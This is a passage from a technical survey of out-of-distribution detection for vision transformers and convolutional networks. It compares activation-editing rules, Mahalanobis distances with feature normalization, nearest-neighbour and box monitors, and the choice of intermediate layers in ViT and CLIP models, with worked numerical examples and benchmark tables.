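ASH also fails on models without attention, so attention is not the cause. ConvNeXt, in the last column of the table, is a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers but has no attention. Like the ViT, it has no ReLU before its linear head, and ASH fails on it just as badly. Zhao and colleagues found the same with MLP-Mixer, which has neither attention nor the usual convolutions and exchanges information between patches through small feed-forward networks. ASH-S scored 33.9% and 19.3% on its two sizes. Unrectified features are now common. Of ten highly accurate ImageNet classifiers that Guglielmo and Masana list, only two have penultimate features that are never negative.

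### Why scaling and pruning go wrong

SCALE's multiplier is $e^r$, where $r = Q/Q_p$ is the sum of all the features divided by the sum of those above the cut-off. The following vectors have four features each, and the two largest are above the cut-off.

| Features | $Q$ | $Q_p$ | $r$ | Multiplier $e^r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 1, 1) | 8 | 6 | 1.33 | 3.8 |
| (4, 2, −1, −1) | 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 1.9 |
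| (4, 2, −3, −4) | −1 | 6 | −0.17 | 0.85 |

Non-negative features keep the multiplier at 2.7 or more. In the last row it is below 1, so the step meant to amplify the features shrinks them. The two largest features are identical in all three rows, so the multiplier changes only because the negative activation grows. Shrinking every input equally would do little harm, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but scaling inputs by different amounts can change that order. Strong negative features are not in themselves a sign of an anomaly, since they may be typical of a class.

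In a ViT, $Q$ is an especially poor measure of how widely the activation is spread. Layer normalization centres the class token's values on zero, then applies a learned scale and shift to each feature. If the scale were the same for every feature and the shift were zero, $Q$ would be zero for every image and SCALE would do nothing. In a real ViT, $Q$ depends on which features happen to have large learned scales and shifts.

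The ratio can't be the main reason for ASH's collapse, since ASH-P doesn't use it and falls just as far as ASH-S. Pruning alone causes the drop. In a rectified network, the features below the cut-off are close to zero, so removing them changes the class scores only a little, but in an unrectified network they include the largest negative values. Suppose a class has weights (1, 1, −1, −1) for the unrectified features (4, 2, −3, −4). Its score is 4 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 13, and pruning the bottom half of the features reduces it to 6. For the rectified features (4, 2, 1, 1) and weights of 1, pruning reduces the score only from 8 to 6.

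*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) gives a similar explanation. ASH relies on sparse features, in which a few large values stand out from many near zero, but layer normalization spreads a transformer's activation across all the features. In the paper's ImageNet tests, ASH scored 36.8% on ViT-B/16 and 53.4% on Swin-B. SCALE was 8 points worse than the energy score on the ViT but 1 point better on the Swin, so scaling isn't harmful on every transformer.

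The sign of the features doesn't explain all the results, however. Zhao and colleagues also tested ViT-B/16 models fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose features are also unrectified. ASH-S reached 91.1% and 84.3%, only about 6 and 5 points below the energy score's 97.2% and 88.8%, and ASH-P lost even less. This milder result may not hold for other ViTs. For ASH on CIFAR-100, Zhao and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 60%, but Müller and Hein (2025) measured 80% and 94% with two different ViTs in *Mahalanobis++*.

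Editing rules can also fail on networks with rectified features. Guglielmo and Masana checked SCALE's assumption about the mean and spread of activations on the four main OpenOOD set-ups, which all use convolutional networks with rectified features, and found that the assumption failed on three. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, SCALE lowered the energy score's AUROC from 90.0% to 85.2%. Müller and Hein tested a ResNet-50 that was more accurate than the usual one (80.9% against about 76%). Its energy score had an FPR95 of 95.9%, which ReAct worsened to 99.4%. The training recipe can therefore make an editing rule fail even on the architecture it was designed for.

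### Ranked Activation Shift

Guglielmo and Masana's remedy uses the order of the penultimate features and ignores their size. It first sorts the features of each training image from largest to smallest, then averages the sorted lists to get a profile of the average largest value, the average second-largest value and so on. At run time, it replaces each feature of the new input with the profile value of the same rank. It then passes the edited features through the linear head to compute the energy score.

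Suppose the profile is (3, 1, −1, −2) and a new input has the features (−4, 4, 2, −3). The largest feature, 4, becomes 3, then 2 becomes 1, −3 becomes −1, and −4 becomes −2, so the edited vector is (−2, 3, 1, −1). Every input ends up with the same four values, though their order can differ. The method works with negative features because it never divides one sum by another or sets anything to zero.

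Raising features that are too low improves detection, and so does lowering those that are too high. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, raising alone improved the energy score's AUROC by 2.2 points, lowering alone by 2.0, and doing both by 2.9. ReAct's explanation, that OOD inputs have a few abnormally high features, is therefore incomplete. Most of the gain came from reducing the variation among scores. The standard deviation of the energy score fell from 4.4 to 3.1 for normal images and from 2.5 to 1.9 on average for OOD images, while the means hardly changed.

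The method has no settings to tune and needs only unlabelled normal images, which don't have to come from the training set. It left the ViT's accuracy at 81.1%. But its AUROC on ViT-B/16 is 81.5%, only half a point above MSP's, and on ResNet-50 it does worse than ReAct, ASH-S and SCALE. Applying it after every ViT block instead of only to the penultimate features didn't improve the AUROC, which was 81.3%.

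Other repairs perform about as well. Guglielmo and Masana also tested AdaSCALE, a successor to SCALE that sets the cut-off for each image according to how much its activations change when the image changes slightly. It reached 82.4% on the same ViT but needs an additional backward pass through the network. Zhao and colleagues divide the range of feature values into 100 intervals and measure how much the features in each interval contribute, on average, to a training image's highest class score. They then multiply a new input's features by factors proportional to those contributions. Because the factors come from the classifier's training data, they can suit negative values as well as positive ones. With their ViT-B/16 and OOD datasets, this raised the energy score's AUROC from 67.7% to 82.7%, compared with 77.4% for MSP.

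In Guglielmo and Masana's test on a ViT, none of these methods matched a plain distance monitor. The Mahalanobis distance on the penultimate features scored 87.2%, compared with 81.5% for Ranked Activation Shift. The order was reversed on ResNet-50, where Ranked Activation Shift scored 86.6% and the Mahalanobis distance scored 66.7%.

### Distance without feature maps

In a ViT, which has no feature maps to average, the Mahalanobis detector can use the class token directly because it is already a fixed-length vector. In a Swin model, averaging over the tokens replaces spatial pooling. Yang and colleagues follow both conventions, which give 768 features for ViT-B/16 and 1,024 for Swin-B. Averaging weights every position equally, whereas the class token gathers information through attention, with weights that depend on the image.

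Fort and colleagues had an early success with this approach when their ViT reached 95.5% on CIFAR-10 images. They compared it with other architectures that were also pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger ImageNet collection with about 21,000 classes, and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Two ResNets of different sizes reached 81.7% and 90.1% with the Mahalanobis distance. The larger ResNet was slightly better than the ViT at classifying CIFAR-100, so accuracy doesn't explain the difference. MLP-Mixer reached 95.3%, almost the same as the ViT, which again suggests that attention is not essential. The gaps were smaller with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the anomalies, where the ViT scored 98.4% and the ResNets about 95%.

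Pretraining with labels contributed to the ViT's result. Fort and colleagues fine-tuned a second ViT that had been pretrained on the images without their labels, and it scored 88.8%. A ViT pretrained with labels scored 93.1% when they stopped its fine-tuning early to roughly match the second ViT's accuracy. Some of this advantage may come from familiarity with the anomalies. The labelled pretraining data had 21,000 classes, which probably included cars, deer and ships, and those are among the CIFAR-10 classes that later counted as new. Labelled pretraining might help less with anomalies that are unlike anything in the pretraining data.

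Müller and Hein's results allow a similar comparison with ImageNet as the normal data. They tested two ViT-B/16 models trained with AugReg, a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularization, but only one was pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 49.6% without the pretraining and 25.7% with it. MSP improved less, from 64.3% to 46.5%.

The Mahalanobis distance doesn't work well on every transformer, even with extensive pretraining. SwinV2-B classifies ImageNet more accurately than the pretrained AugReg ViT (87.1% against 84.5%). But with this distance, SwinV2-B had an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO, a set of OOD images checked to exclude ImageNet's classes, compared with 31.3% for the ViT.

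### Feature length and normalization

Müller and Hein trace the difference to the length of the feature vectors, also called their norm. If the detector's model of Gaussian classes with a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$ were right, the squared length of a feature vector from class $c$ would usually be close to

$$\lVert \phi(x) \rVert^2 \approx \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) + \lVert \mu_c \rVert^2,$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the features' variances. Squared length is a sum over hundreds of features, and chance deviations largely cancel out in such a sum. In SwinV2-B, however, lengths vary far more than the model predicts, both within classes and between them. In the AugReg ViT, they vary roughly as predicted.

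A shared covariance is misleading when classes differ in spread. For example, suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 4 in class A and 1 in class B. If the classes have equally many images, the shared variance is (16 + 1)/2 = 8.5, so the shared standard deviation is about 2.9. An OOD input 3 units from the mean of class B is 3 of that class's standard deviations away, but the detector computes a distance of only 1.03. A normal image of class A 6 units from its class mean is only 1.5 of that class's standard deviations away, but the detector computes 2.06. It therefore ranks the normal image as more anomalous than the OOD input.

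In SwinV2-B, the distance rose with the length of the feature vector for both normal and OOD images. Many OOD images had short vectors, so the detector classified them as normal. Detection improved when Müller and Hein lengthened the vectors of OOD images and got worse when they shortened them. This also explains some failures on plain black or other single-colour images, which produce weak activations and therefore short vectors.

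Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length:

$$\hat\phi(x) = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert}.$$

The builder computes the class means and the covariance matrix from these normalized vectors, and the monitor normalizes each new input in the same way, so only the direction of the vector affects the score. The spread of the classes also becomes more similar. A measure of how much each class's variances deviate from the shared ones fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B and stayed at 0.05 for the AugReg ViT.

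Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on five OOD datasets. These are the average FPR95 values for some of them. All but the ResNet-50 were pretrained on a larger set of images.

| Classifier | MSP | ASH-S | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, AugReg training | 46.5% | 94.9% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained on images with captions | 42.2% | 99.5% | 43.2% | 28.1% |
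| DeiT3-B/16, a ViT with another training recipe | 55.9% | 99.2% | 39.8% | 32.5% |
| SwinV2-B | 43.4% | 77.0% | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 41.7% | 88.5% | 33.6% | 24.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 72.0% | 80.3% | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| Average over all 44 | 52.7% | 90.7% | 42.5% | 34.9% |

Normalization improved detection on 41 of the 44 classifiers. Two of the exceptions were AugReg ViTs, whose feature lengths already fitted the model. The average improvement was 7.6 points. More than one point of that came from a single convolutional network, on which the FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%, but the gain would be substantial without it. ASH-S did worse than MSP on 43 of the 44 classifiers.

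Normalization helped most on artificial images. Müller and Hein ran tests with 17 kinds of noise and counted a test as failed if the monitor accepted at least 10% of the images. The plain Mahalanobis distance failed 10 of the tests with a SwinV2 model and 14 with a ViT pretrained on captions, while the normalized version failed none with either model.

The relative Mahalanobis distance is an older correction that keeps the length of the feature vectors. It fits one more Gaussian to all the training data, ignoring the classes, and subtracts the distance to it from the distance to the nearest class. This should cancel variation unrelated to class. On Müller and Hein's 44 classifiers, it had an average FPR95 of 41.8%, hardly better than the original Mahalanobis distance. Normalizing the features first lowered the average to 38.9%.

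Ranked Activation Shift can also be applied before computing the Mahalanobis distance. Like normalization, it gives every feature vector the same length, but it also equalizes the values within the vector. With a small SwinV2 model, Guglielmo and Masana obtained an FPR95 of 37.6% this way, compared with 38.9% with normalization alone and 52.4% with neither. Normalization brought most of the improvement in that test and is simpler, so it is the natural one to try first on a transformer whose feature statistics are unknown.

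### Nearest neighbours, boxes and on-off patterns

A simpler relative of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors uses only the penultimate features, and its anomaly score is the distance to the $k$-th closest training example. It requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and it scored 84.1% on ViT-B/16 in Guglielmo and Masana's test. But its performance can depend heavily on how many training examples the monitor stores. Yang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 77.8% on their ViT-B/16 with the whole ImageNet training set, 37.0% with a tenth of it and 44.8% with a hundredth. The AUROC of the normalized Mahalanobis distance stayed between 84.1% and 84.8%.

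They attribute the collapse to hubness, a problem in high-dimensional spaces where a few stored points become the nearest neighbours of many inputs, so anomalies can seem close to the training data. Sample size may also matter more directly. A hundredth of the training set contains only about 13 images per class, so for any $k$ above 13, the $k$-th neighbour of even a normal image is likely to belong to another class. Whatever the cause, builders who want to save memory by storing fewer examples should first check how this affects detection.

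Box monitors also work with negative values, but they raise more false alarms on wide layers, such as those of a transformer. In the earlier example with 768 features, the monitor flagged 54% of normal inputs. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) uses the number of features that fall outside the box as the anomaly score. If the monitor in the example raised an alarm only when three or more features fell outside, it would flag about 4% of normal inputs.

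Each class has several boxes, and the score is the smallest count among the boxes of the predicted class. A second version averages this smallest count over all classes, weighted by the classifier's probabilities, which helps when the classifier is unsure. The number of boxes per class is the square root of the number of training images in that class. For ImageNet, that means about 35 boxes per class. With 768 features, these boxes require 54 million stored limits, while storing the features of all the training images would take about 980 million numbers.

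Yahiaoui and colleagues developed the box method mainly for convolutional networks, where they summarize each channel by its minimum, its maximum and the share of positions at which it is active. They also tested it on ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, a small Swin model, using the last block's output and the same settings as for the convolutional networks. On near OOD, the version with weighted counts had the highest AUROC of all methods compared, 82.3% on the ViT and 83.0% on the Swin, while the Mahalanobis distance reached 79.0% and 75.2%. On far OOD, the box method scored 92.0% and 93.0%, slightly below the best results of 92.8% and 93.2%.

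These results are promising for a method that stores only ranges. They also show that modeling correlations in detail isn't always necessary, as Henzinger and colleagues had found on handwritten digits. But the comparison omits the normalized Mahalanobis distance, which might have closed the gap, especially on the Swin. It also covers only two transformers, one training set and one block, so box monitors have still had little testing on transformers.

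There is even less evidence for on-off patterns. Before building the boxes, Yahiaoui and colleagues group the training images. For ReLU networks they group them by which neurons are active, but for transformers they use the output of the last block. Thresholding a ViT's penultimate features at zero would record only their signs, which have no on-off meaning without ReLU. The closest equivalents to ReLU activations are the GELU outputs inside each block's feed-forward network, which never fall below about −0.17. A pattern monitor could read the class token's 3,072 activations there, but a binary decision diagram can handle only about 200 neurons in practice.

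## Which layers of a vision transformer best reveal out-of-distribution images?

Nearly all the transformer results so far come from monitors that use the penultimate features or the last block. A ViT-B/16 has eleven earlier blocks, and two 2025 studies seem to disagree about their value. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) tested seven kinds of image model layer by layer and found that the last layer was usually the best. Guglielmo and Masana (2025) found that hidden layers in a ViT-B/16 could achieve an AUROC up to 11 points higher than the logits. Both findings can be right because the two groups computed scores from activations differently.

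### Every layer through the final head

Meza De la Jara and colleagues passed the vector from each layer straight to the model's final head. For a supervised ViT (one trained on labelled images), this means applying the linear head to the output of block 5, for example, and taking the maximum softmax probability. This requires no extra training, and residual connections make it possible because the vector after block 5 has the right length and already holds part of the final content. But the head was trained only on the final vector, so poor detection at block 5 could mean either that the block's output contains little information about anomalies or that the head is poorly suited to extracting it.

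The other models learned from images without labels (MAE, MoCo v3 and DINOv2) or from images with captions (CLIP, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder). CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, whose training gives an image and its caption similar vectors. To build a classifier from it, a developer writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". The classifier then picks the phrase whose vector forms the smallest angle with the image's vector. With $I_\ell(x)$ for the image vector from layer $\ell$ after CLIP's usual final projection, and $T_j$ for the vector of phrase $j$, the score of a layer is

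$$S_\ell(x) = \max_j \frac{e^{\cos(I_\ell(x),\,T_j)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(I_\ell(x),\,T_k)/\tau}}.$$

This score, maximum concept matching (MCM), is the MSP computed with cosines instead of logits. A low value suggests an anomaly. The temperature $\tau$, which is 1 in the main experiments, controls how sharply the score favours the closest phrase.

No intermediate layer was reliably better than the last at revealing out-of-distribution images. The normal images came from ImageNet, and the anomalies came from iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), and a collection of textures. AUROC rose steadily with depth in CLIP's ViT-B/16 and in Perception Encoder, and early layers were generally weak in every model. Isolated exceptions included a lower FPR95 at layer 3 of DINOv2 and small advantages for middle layers in MAE and MoCo v3.

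On medical images, the last layer can be a poor choice even with the same scoring method. In *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026), Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues repeated the test with UniMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. Early layers did best when the normal data were microscope images of tissue, and middle layers when they were brain MRI scans. Rai and colleagues attribute this to the importance of fine texture in tissue and anatomical structure in brain scans.

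The last layer was a weak baseline in these tests. With brain MRI as the normal data, its AUROC on far OOD images was 8.6%, so it usually scored anomalies as more normal than real brain scans. This may be partly because the brain classifier had only four phrases. A softmax over four phrases measures how much better an image fits one phrase than the other three, even if it fits none of them well.

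### Why averaging layers helps CLIP more than supervised ViTs

Meza De la Jara and colleagues next averaged the scores of several layers, always including the last:

$$\bar S_C(x) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{\ell \in C} S_\ell(x),$$

where $C$ is the chosen set. Sets of three to six layers worked best. Averaging clearly lowered the FPR95 of the smaller CLIP models. MAE and MoCo v3 gained moderately, SigLIP 2 and DINOv2 gained less reliably, and supervised ViTs hardly changed. In the larger CLIP ViT-L/14 and in Perception Encoder, adding too many layers made detection worse.

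Averaging scores across layers helps when the layers make different errors. Suppose that in each of two layers, the scores for normal and OOD images follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of 76.0%. If the random variations in the two layers' scores are independent, they partly cancel in the average and the AUROC rises to 84.1%, but if they have a correlation of 0.9, it rises to only 76.6%.

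Two measurements suggest that CLIP's layers are closer to the first case. One is SVCCA, which compares two layers by looking for directions in each that vary together. This similarity falls quickly with distance between layers in CLIP but slowly in supervised ViTs, a sign of redundancy in the latter. The other is how often two layers predict the same class when each is passed through the final head. In the smaller CLIP models, layers agree across a wide range of depths, whereas in supervised ViTs mostly neighbouring layers agree. CLIP's layers therefore differ in content but still predict the same classes, which makes them well suited to averaging.

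The layers of supervised ViTs are similar in content but give different predictions. A mismatch between the early layers and the final head could explain both of these seemingly contradictory findings. Meza De la Jara and colleagues observed that the early layers produce almost uniform class probabilities. With a thousand classes, the maximum probability is close to 0.001 for every image. Adding a nearly constant number to every score barely changes the ranking of the images, so averaging across layers would have almost no effect, whatever the early layers contain.

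The paper also gives a theoretical argument, part of which can't be right. It concludes that averaging makes the expected gap between normal and OOD scores larger than the gap at the best single layer. But the gap after averaging is just the average of the layers' gaps, so two layers with gaps of 0.2 and 0.4 give 0.3, which is smaller than 0.4. Averaging can improve on the best layer only by reducing the spread of the scores, as in the bell-curve example.

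### Choosing layers from normal images alone

For a network with 12 blocks, there are 562 possible sets of up to five layers that include the last. A builder with sample anomalies could simply test them, but Meza De la Jara and colleagues wanted a rule that uses only unlabelled normal images. For each set, they compute the averaged scores of these images, sort the scores into a histogram with $B$ bins, and calculate its entropy,

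$$H(C) = -\sum_{b=1}^{B} p_b \log p_b,$$

where $p_b$ is the share of images in bin $b$. They keep the set with the lowest entropy. With four bins, for example, the entropy is 0.59 if one bin holds 85% of the images and the others 5% each, and 1.39 if the images are spread evenly. The rule prefers the concentrated scores, on the assumption that anomalies are more likely to fall outside a narrow range.

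Low entropy doesn't guarantee good detection. A score that was identical for every image would have an entropy of zero and detect nothing. The case for the rule is therefore empirical: across sets of CLIP layers, lower entropy tended to go with lower FPR95, and the relationship was stronger for small sets. These are the FPR95 values with ImageNet as the normal data:

| OOD images | ViT-B/16, last layer | ViT-B/16, chosen layers | ViT-B/32, last layer | ViT-B/32, chosen layers |
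|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.7% | 16.0% | 33.9% | 12.0% |
| SUN | 37.4% | 45.6% | 41.0% | 29.0% |
| Places | 43.7% | 35.7% | 46.7% | 35.7% |
| Textures | 57.3% | 25.5% | 60.9% | 39.4% |
| Average | 42.3% | 30.7% | 45.6% | 29.0% |

The average improvement is large for a method that needs no training, but with ViT-B/16 the monitor misses more images from SUN than before. Using the same layers made images from Places easier to detect, although both datasets consist of scenes. In the ViT-B/16 results of Meza De la Jara and colleagues, the largest gain is on textures, which doesn't support their claim that scene datasets benefit most because early layers retain layout and background.

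The gain also depends on the scoring method and the model. GL-MCM, which adds local image features to the score, has an average FPR95 of 35.3% with the same ViT-B/16, so it achieves more than half of the improvement without choosing layers. Averaging layers lowered FPR95 only from 17.5% to 15.5% with CSP, which also compares images with phrases for things outside the normal classes. With CLIP's ViT-L/14, averaging layers had practically no effect (37.2% against 37.1%).

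Detection of near-OOD images also improved. On two datasets similar to ImageNet, the average AUROC rose from 68.1% to 75.7%, but the monitor still accepted about three quarters of the anomalies as normal at the usual threshold.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from choosing layers by entropy. Meza De la Jara and colleagues report that randomly chosen sets of layers do about as well on average, though with widely varying results. This suggests that averaging layers provides much of the benefit and that the entropy rule mainly protects against an unlucky choice. The best sets also vary with the normal data. When the researchers ranked the sets using the test anomalies, the top 50 for ImageNet and the top 50 for Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, had only four in common. This is a reason to repeat the selection for each new classifier.

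The choice of layers can become unstable when there is little normal data. Meza De la Jara and colleagues had 50,000 ImageNet images and found similar results with 16 to 128 bins. Rai and colleagues had fewer than 1,000 brain scans, and changing the number of bins lowered the AUROC by as much as 19.3%. A histogram with 64 bins would have about 15 scans per bin on average, so chance can alter its entropy. Rai and colleagues therefore calculate the entropy with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins and choose the layers with the lowest average.

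With a second medical model, BioMedCLIP, the last layer alone had an AUROC of 90.4% on near OOD images for the brain classifier. Using the layers chosen with 16 bins reduced it to 50.0%, no better than chance, while using those chosen with the averaged entropy raised it to 97.3%. But on near OOD images for the tissue classifier, the averaged rule lowered BioMedCLIP's AUROC from 52.7% to 36.4%. The new score tended to rank these images in the wrong order, and the builder could not have detected this from the normal data.

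### An energy score from each hidden layer

Guglielmo and Masana didn't use the final head. They put the activations $a_{\ell,i}$ of each hidden layer into the energy formula as if they were logits:

$$E_\ell(x) = -\log \sum_i e^{a_{\ell,i}(x)}.$$

The exponential makes the largest activations dominate the energy. For a layer with activations (5, 1, 0, −2), the energy is −5.03, close to the negative of the largest value. The score therefore mostly reflects the values of a layer's largest activations and does not depend on which units produce them.

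At the logits, there is a reason to expect low energy for normal images, because training pushes up the score of the correct class. Hidden units have no such link to classes. Some of the best-performing layers in a ResNet-18 gave OOD images the lower energy, the opposite of what the score assumes. Guglielmo and Masana therefore used an oracle, a hypothetical selector that knows which test images are anomalies. It chooses the best hidden layer and also decides whether high or low energy should count as anomalous. These are its AUROC values on ViT-B/16, compared with the ordinary energy score at the logits:

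| Normal data | Near OOD, logits | Near OOD, best hidden layer | Far OOD, logits | Far OOD, best hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 79.4% | 93.9% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.8% | 81.4% | 87.2% | 98.0% |
| ImageNet-200 (200 classes) | 69.7% | 62.2% | 83.5% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet-1K (all 1,000 classes) | 62.9% | 74.1% | 78.7% | 88.4% |

The hidden layers outperform the logits in four of the eight comparisons. They can do worse because the oracle selection covered only hidden layers. Their figures are upper bounds, since a deployed monitor has no labelled anomalies with which to choose the layer or the direction of the score. Choosing the direction alone can make a useless layer look useful, because reversing the score turns an AUROC of 30% into 70%.

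On ImageNet-1K, the gain also comes partly from a weak baseline. Averaged over the five OOD datasets, the oracle's AUROC is about 82.7%, compared with 72.4% for the energy score at the logits. The earlier comparison of editing rules on ViT-B/16 also lists 72.4% for the energy score, along with 81.0% for MSP and 87.2% for the Mahalanobis distance on the penultimate features. If the two sets of figures are comparable, the oracle's hidden-layer energy score is only about 1.7 points better than MSP and about 4.5 points worse than the Mahalanobis distance, which needs no oracle.

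Guglielmo and Masana also tried to avoid relying on the oracle, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. For each image, they collected the energies of all layers into one vector and scored it in three ways: by its Mahalanobis distance from the training data, by its distance to the nearest training examples, and by how badly a small neural network reconstructed it.

| Score | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
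| Energy at the logits | 87.6% | 91.2% |
| All layers, Mahalanobis distance | 66.5% | 87.6% |
| All layers, nearest neighbours | 85.1% | 89.0% |
| All layers, reconstruction error | 81.8% | 86.2% |

None of the three matched the logits on average. The Mahalanobis version beat the logits on three of the four far OOD datasets, including handwritten digits (99.1% against 94.3%), but on Places it scored 63.7% against their 89.3%. Combining layers without knowing the anomalies in advance can improve detection of some kinds of image and make it much worse for others.

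### The score and the part of the block

The two studies disagree partly because they used different methods. Passing an early layer's output through the final head understates what the layer contains if the head doesn't suit it. Taking the energy of the raw activations avoids this, but letting an oracle choose the layer overstates how well a monitor could perform. The studies also examined different parts of the ViT. Meza De la Jara and colleagues used the running sum after each layer, which carries over most of the previous layer's content. Guglielmo and Masana searched only the fully connected layers of the feed-forward networks, whose outputs can change more abruptly from block to block.

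Whether earlier layers help can depend on the score, even when the read-out stays the same. With CLIP's ViT-B/32, averaging chosen layers raised the AUROC of MCM from 89.9% to 93.4% but lowered that of the largest raw class score from 83.2% to 82.3%. With ViT-B/16, averaging raised the energy score's AUROC from 36.2% at the last layer to 38.6%, which is still worse than chance (50%). A layer found to be best with one score may therefore not be best with another.

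Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, compared different places within each block, though for classification rather than anomaly detection. They froze a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the class token after each of eight operations in every block. On images with speckle noise, the best probe reached an accuracy of 63.4% on the activations just after GELU, 59.8% on the block's output and 58.0% on the feed-forward output before the addition. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the activations after GELU did worst, with 85.3% against 92.1% for the block's output. The feed-forward output did worst on eight of the eleven datasets. These differences are large enough that anyone building a monitor should compare several places within a block, but they don't show which is best for detecting anomalies.

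### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining on captions isn't enough to make a model's intermediate layers useful for detecting out-of-distribution images. SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder were also pretrained on captions, but they gained less consistently from averaging across layers than the smaller CLIP models did. Model size also matters, since CLIP's larger ViT-L/14 gained almost nothing.

Fine-tuning seems to move useful information towards the end of the network. When Odonnat and colleagues fine-tuned their ViT on a dataset before probing it, the last layers were the most accurate. Without fine-tuning, the last layers became less accurate as the new images differed more from the pretraining data, and the middle layers declined less. Many deployed classifiers are fine-tuned, which favours using late layers to recognize their normal classes.

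Middle layers aren't necessarily better for detecting shifted images. A probe works well on noisy images if noise barely changes the activations, but a monitor can detect the noise only if the activations change. The most robust layer for classification could therefore be the least useful for detecting noise.

The advantage of middle layers is also small in some tests. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained classifiers on the intermediate layers of ViTs and compared the best of them with one trained on the last layer. The best intermediate-layer classifier was more accurate by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two shifted datasets and less accurate by 0.2 points on a third. *Vertical Fusion* (2026) attributes such limited gains to the fact that a ViT's features develop gradually, so no single layer has much that its neighbours lack.

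Middle-to-late layers have a clearer advantage when the task requires detail about small regions. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tests a detector that uses features from the 24-layer version of DINOv2 to mark anomalous pixels. Layers 16 and 21 did better than layers 1, 6, 12 and the last layer. A classifier that gives one label to the whole image may not need as much local detail.

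### Near and far OOD

New classes that resemble the training classes should be easiest to detect in late layers, where the network separates classes. Images with unfamiliar colours or textures could already stand out earlier. The CIFAR results with ViT-B/16 fit this expectation, since the best hidden layer detects far OOD images better than the logits do, but near OOD images worse. The ImageNet results don't fit it, since hidden layers do better than the logits on both kinds with all 1,000 classes and worse on both with 200. One reason may be that Zhang and colleagues divided ImageNet's OOD datasets into near and far by how well existing detectors performed, not by how close they were in meaning to the training classes.

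Convolutional networks show a pattern similar to the one on CIFAR. In *Prototype Fusion*, Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026) compared an image's features with each class's average features at the last three stages of the network, then averaged the highest cosine similarity from each stage. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, this method detected house-number images much better than MSP did (95.5% AUROC against 72.9%), but did slightly worse on CIFAR-10 images (74.5% against 75.6%). Using three stages also worked better on average than using only the last, and weighting them equally worked better than favouring any one. These findings may not carry over to ViTs, because all the tests used convolutional networks, although Gul and colleagues call the method architecture-agnostic.

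### New classes and changed image quality

The best evidence that early layers detect blur, noise and similar changes also comes from a convolutional network. Guglielmo and Masana trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on images with 19 kinds of corruption. For every kind, the hidden layer chosen by the oracle detected the corrupted images better than the logits did. Using that layer instead of the logits raised AUROC from 84.4% to 99.7% for Gaussian noise and from 56.5% to 83.0% for changed brightness. Layers at many depths did better than the logits, and the first ones seemed to be good candidates. For new classes, the best layers tended to be later in the network.

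A ViT could behave in the same way. Meza De la Jara and colleagues matched the activations of CLIP's ViT-B/16 with descriptive words and found that words for colours and textures were most common in layers 2 to 5, and words for objects in layers 9 to 12. The success of early layers on tissue images also supports this possibility. But neither result shows whether early ViT layers detect corrupted photographs. If they do, a monitor that uses them may also raise many false alarms on blurred images that the classifier still labels correctly.

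### Distances at every layer

A Mahalanobis distance fitted separately at each block would test intermediate layers more fairly than the methods used in either of the main studies. It doesn't depend on the final head, it accounts for which units are active, and larger distances always count as more anomalous. Anthony and Kamnitsas measured such distances throughout their convolutional networks and found that including the last hidden layer could make detection worse. In an equally weighted sum over the layers of a ResNet-18, leaving that layer out raised the AUROC from 64.5% to 71.4% for X-rays with pacemakers, and from 64.3% to 70.3% for X-rays of women given to a classifier trained only on men. Meza De la Jara and colleagues, by contrast, included the last layer in every set.

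The evidence for ViTs is less detailed. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) uses a Mahalanobis distance between a network's internal features and those of its training data to decide how far to trust a prediction. With a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, larger distances went with worse predictions, with a rank correlation of 0.39 (1 would be a perfect match). This result doesn't show how early, middle and late blocks compare.

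## Which layers matter in transformer text classifiers?

Since 2021, researchers have measured Mahalanobis distances at every layer of text transformers, which is still rare for image transformers. The usual approach was to measure the distance only at the last layer. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) found that the Mahalanobis distance and several variants worked much better than Euclidean distance for detecting out-of-domain inputs.

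### Distances from all twelve layers

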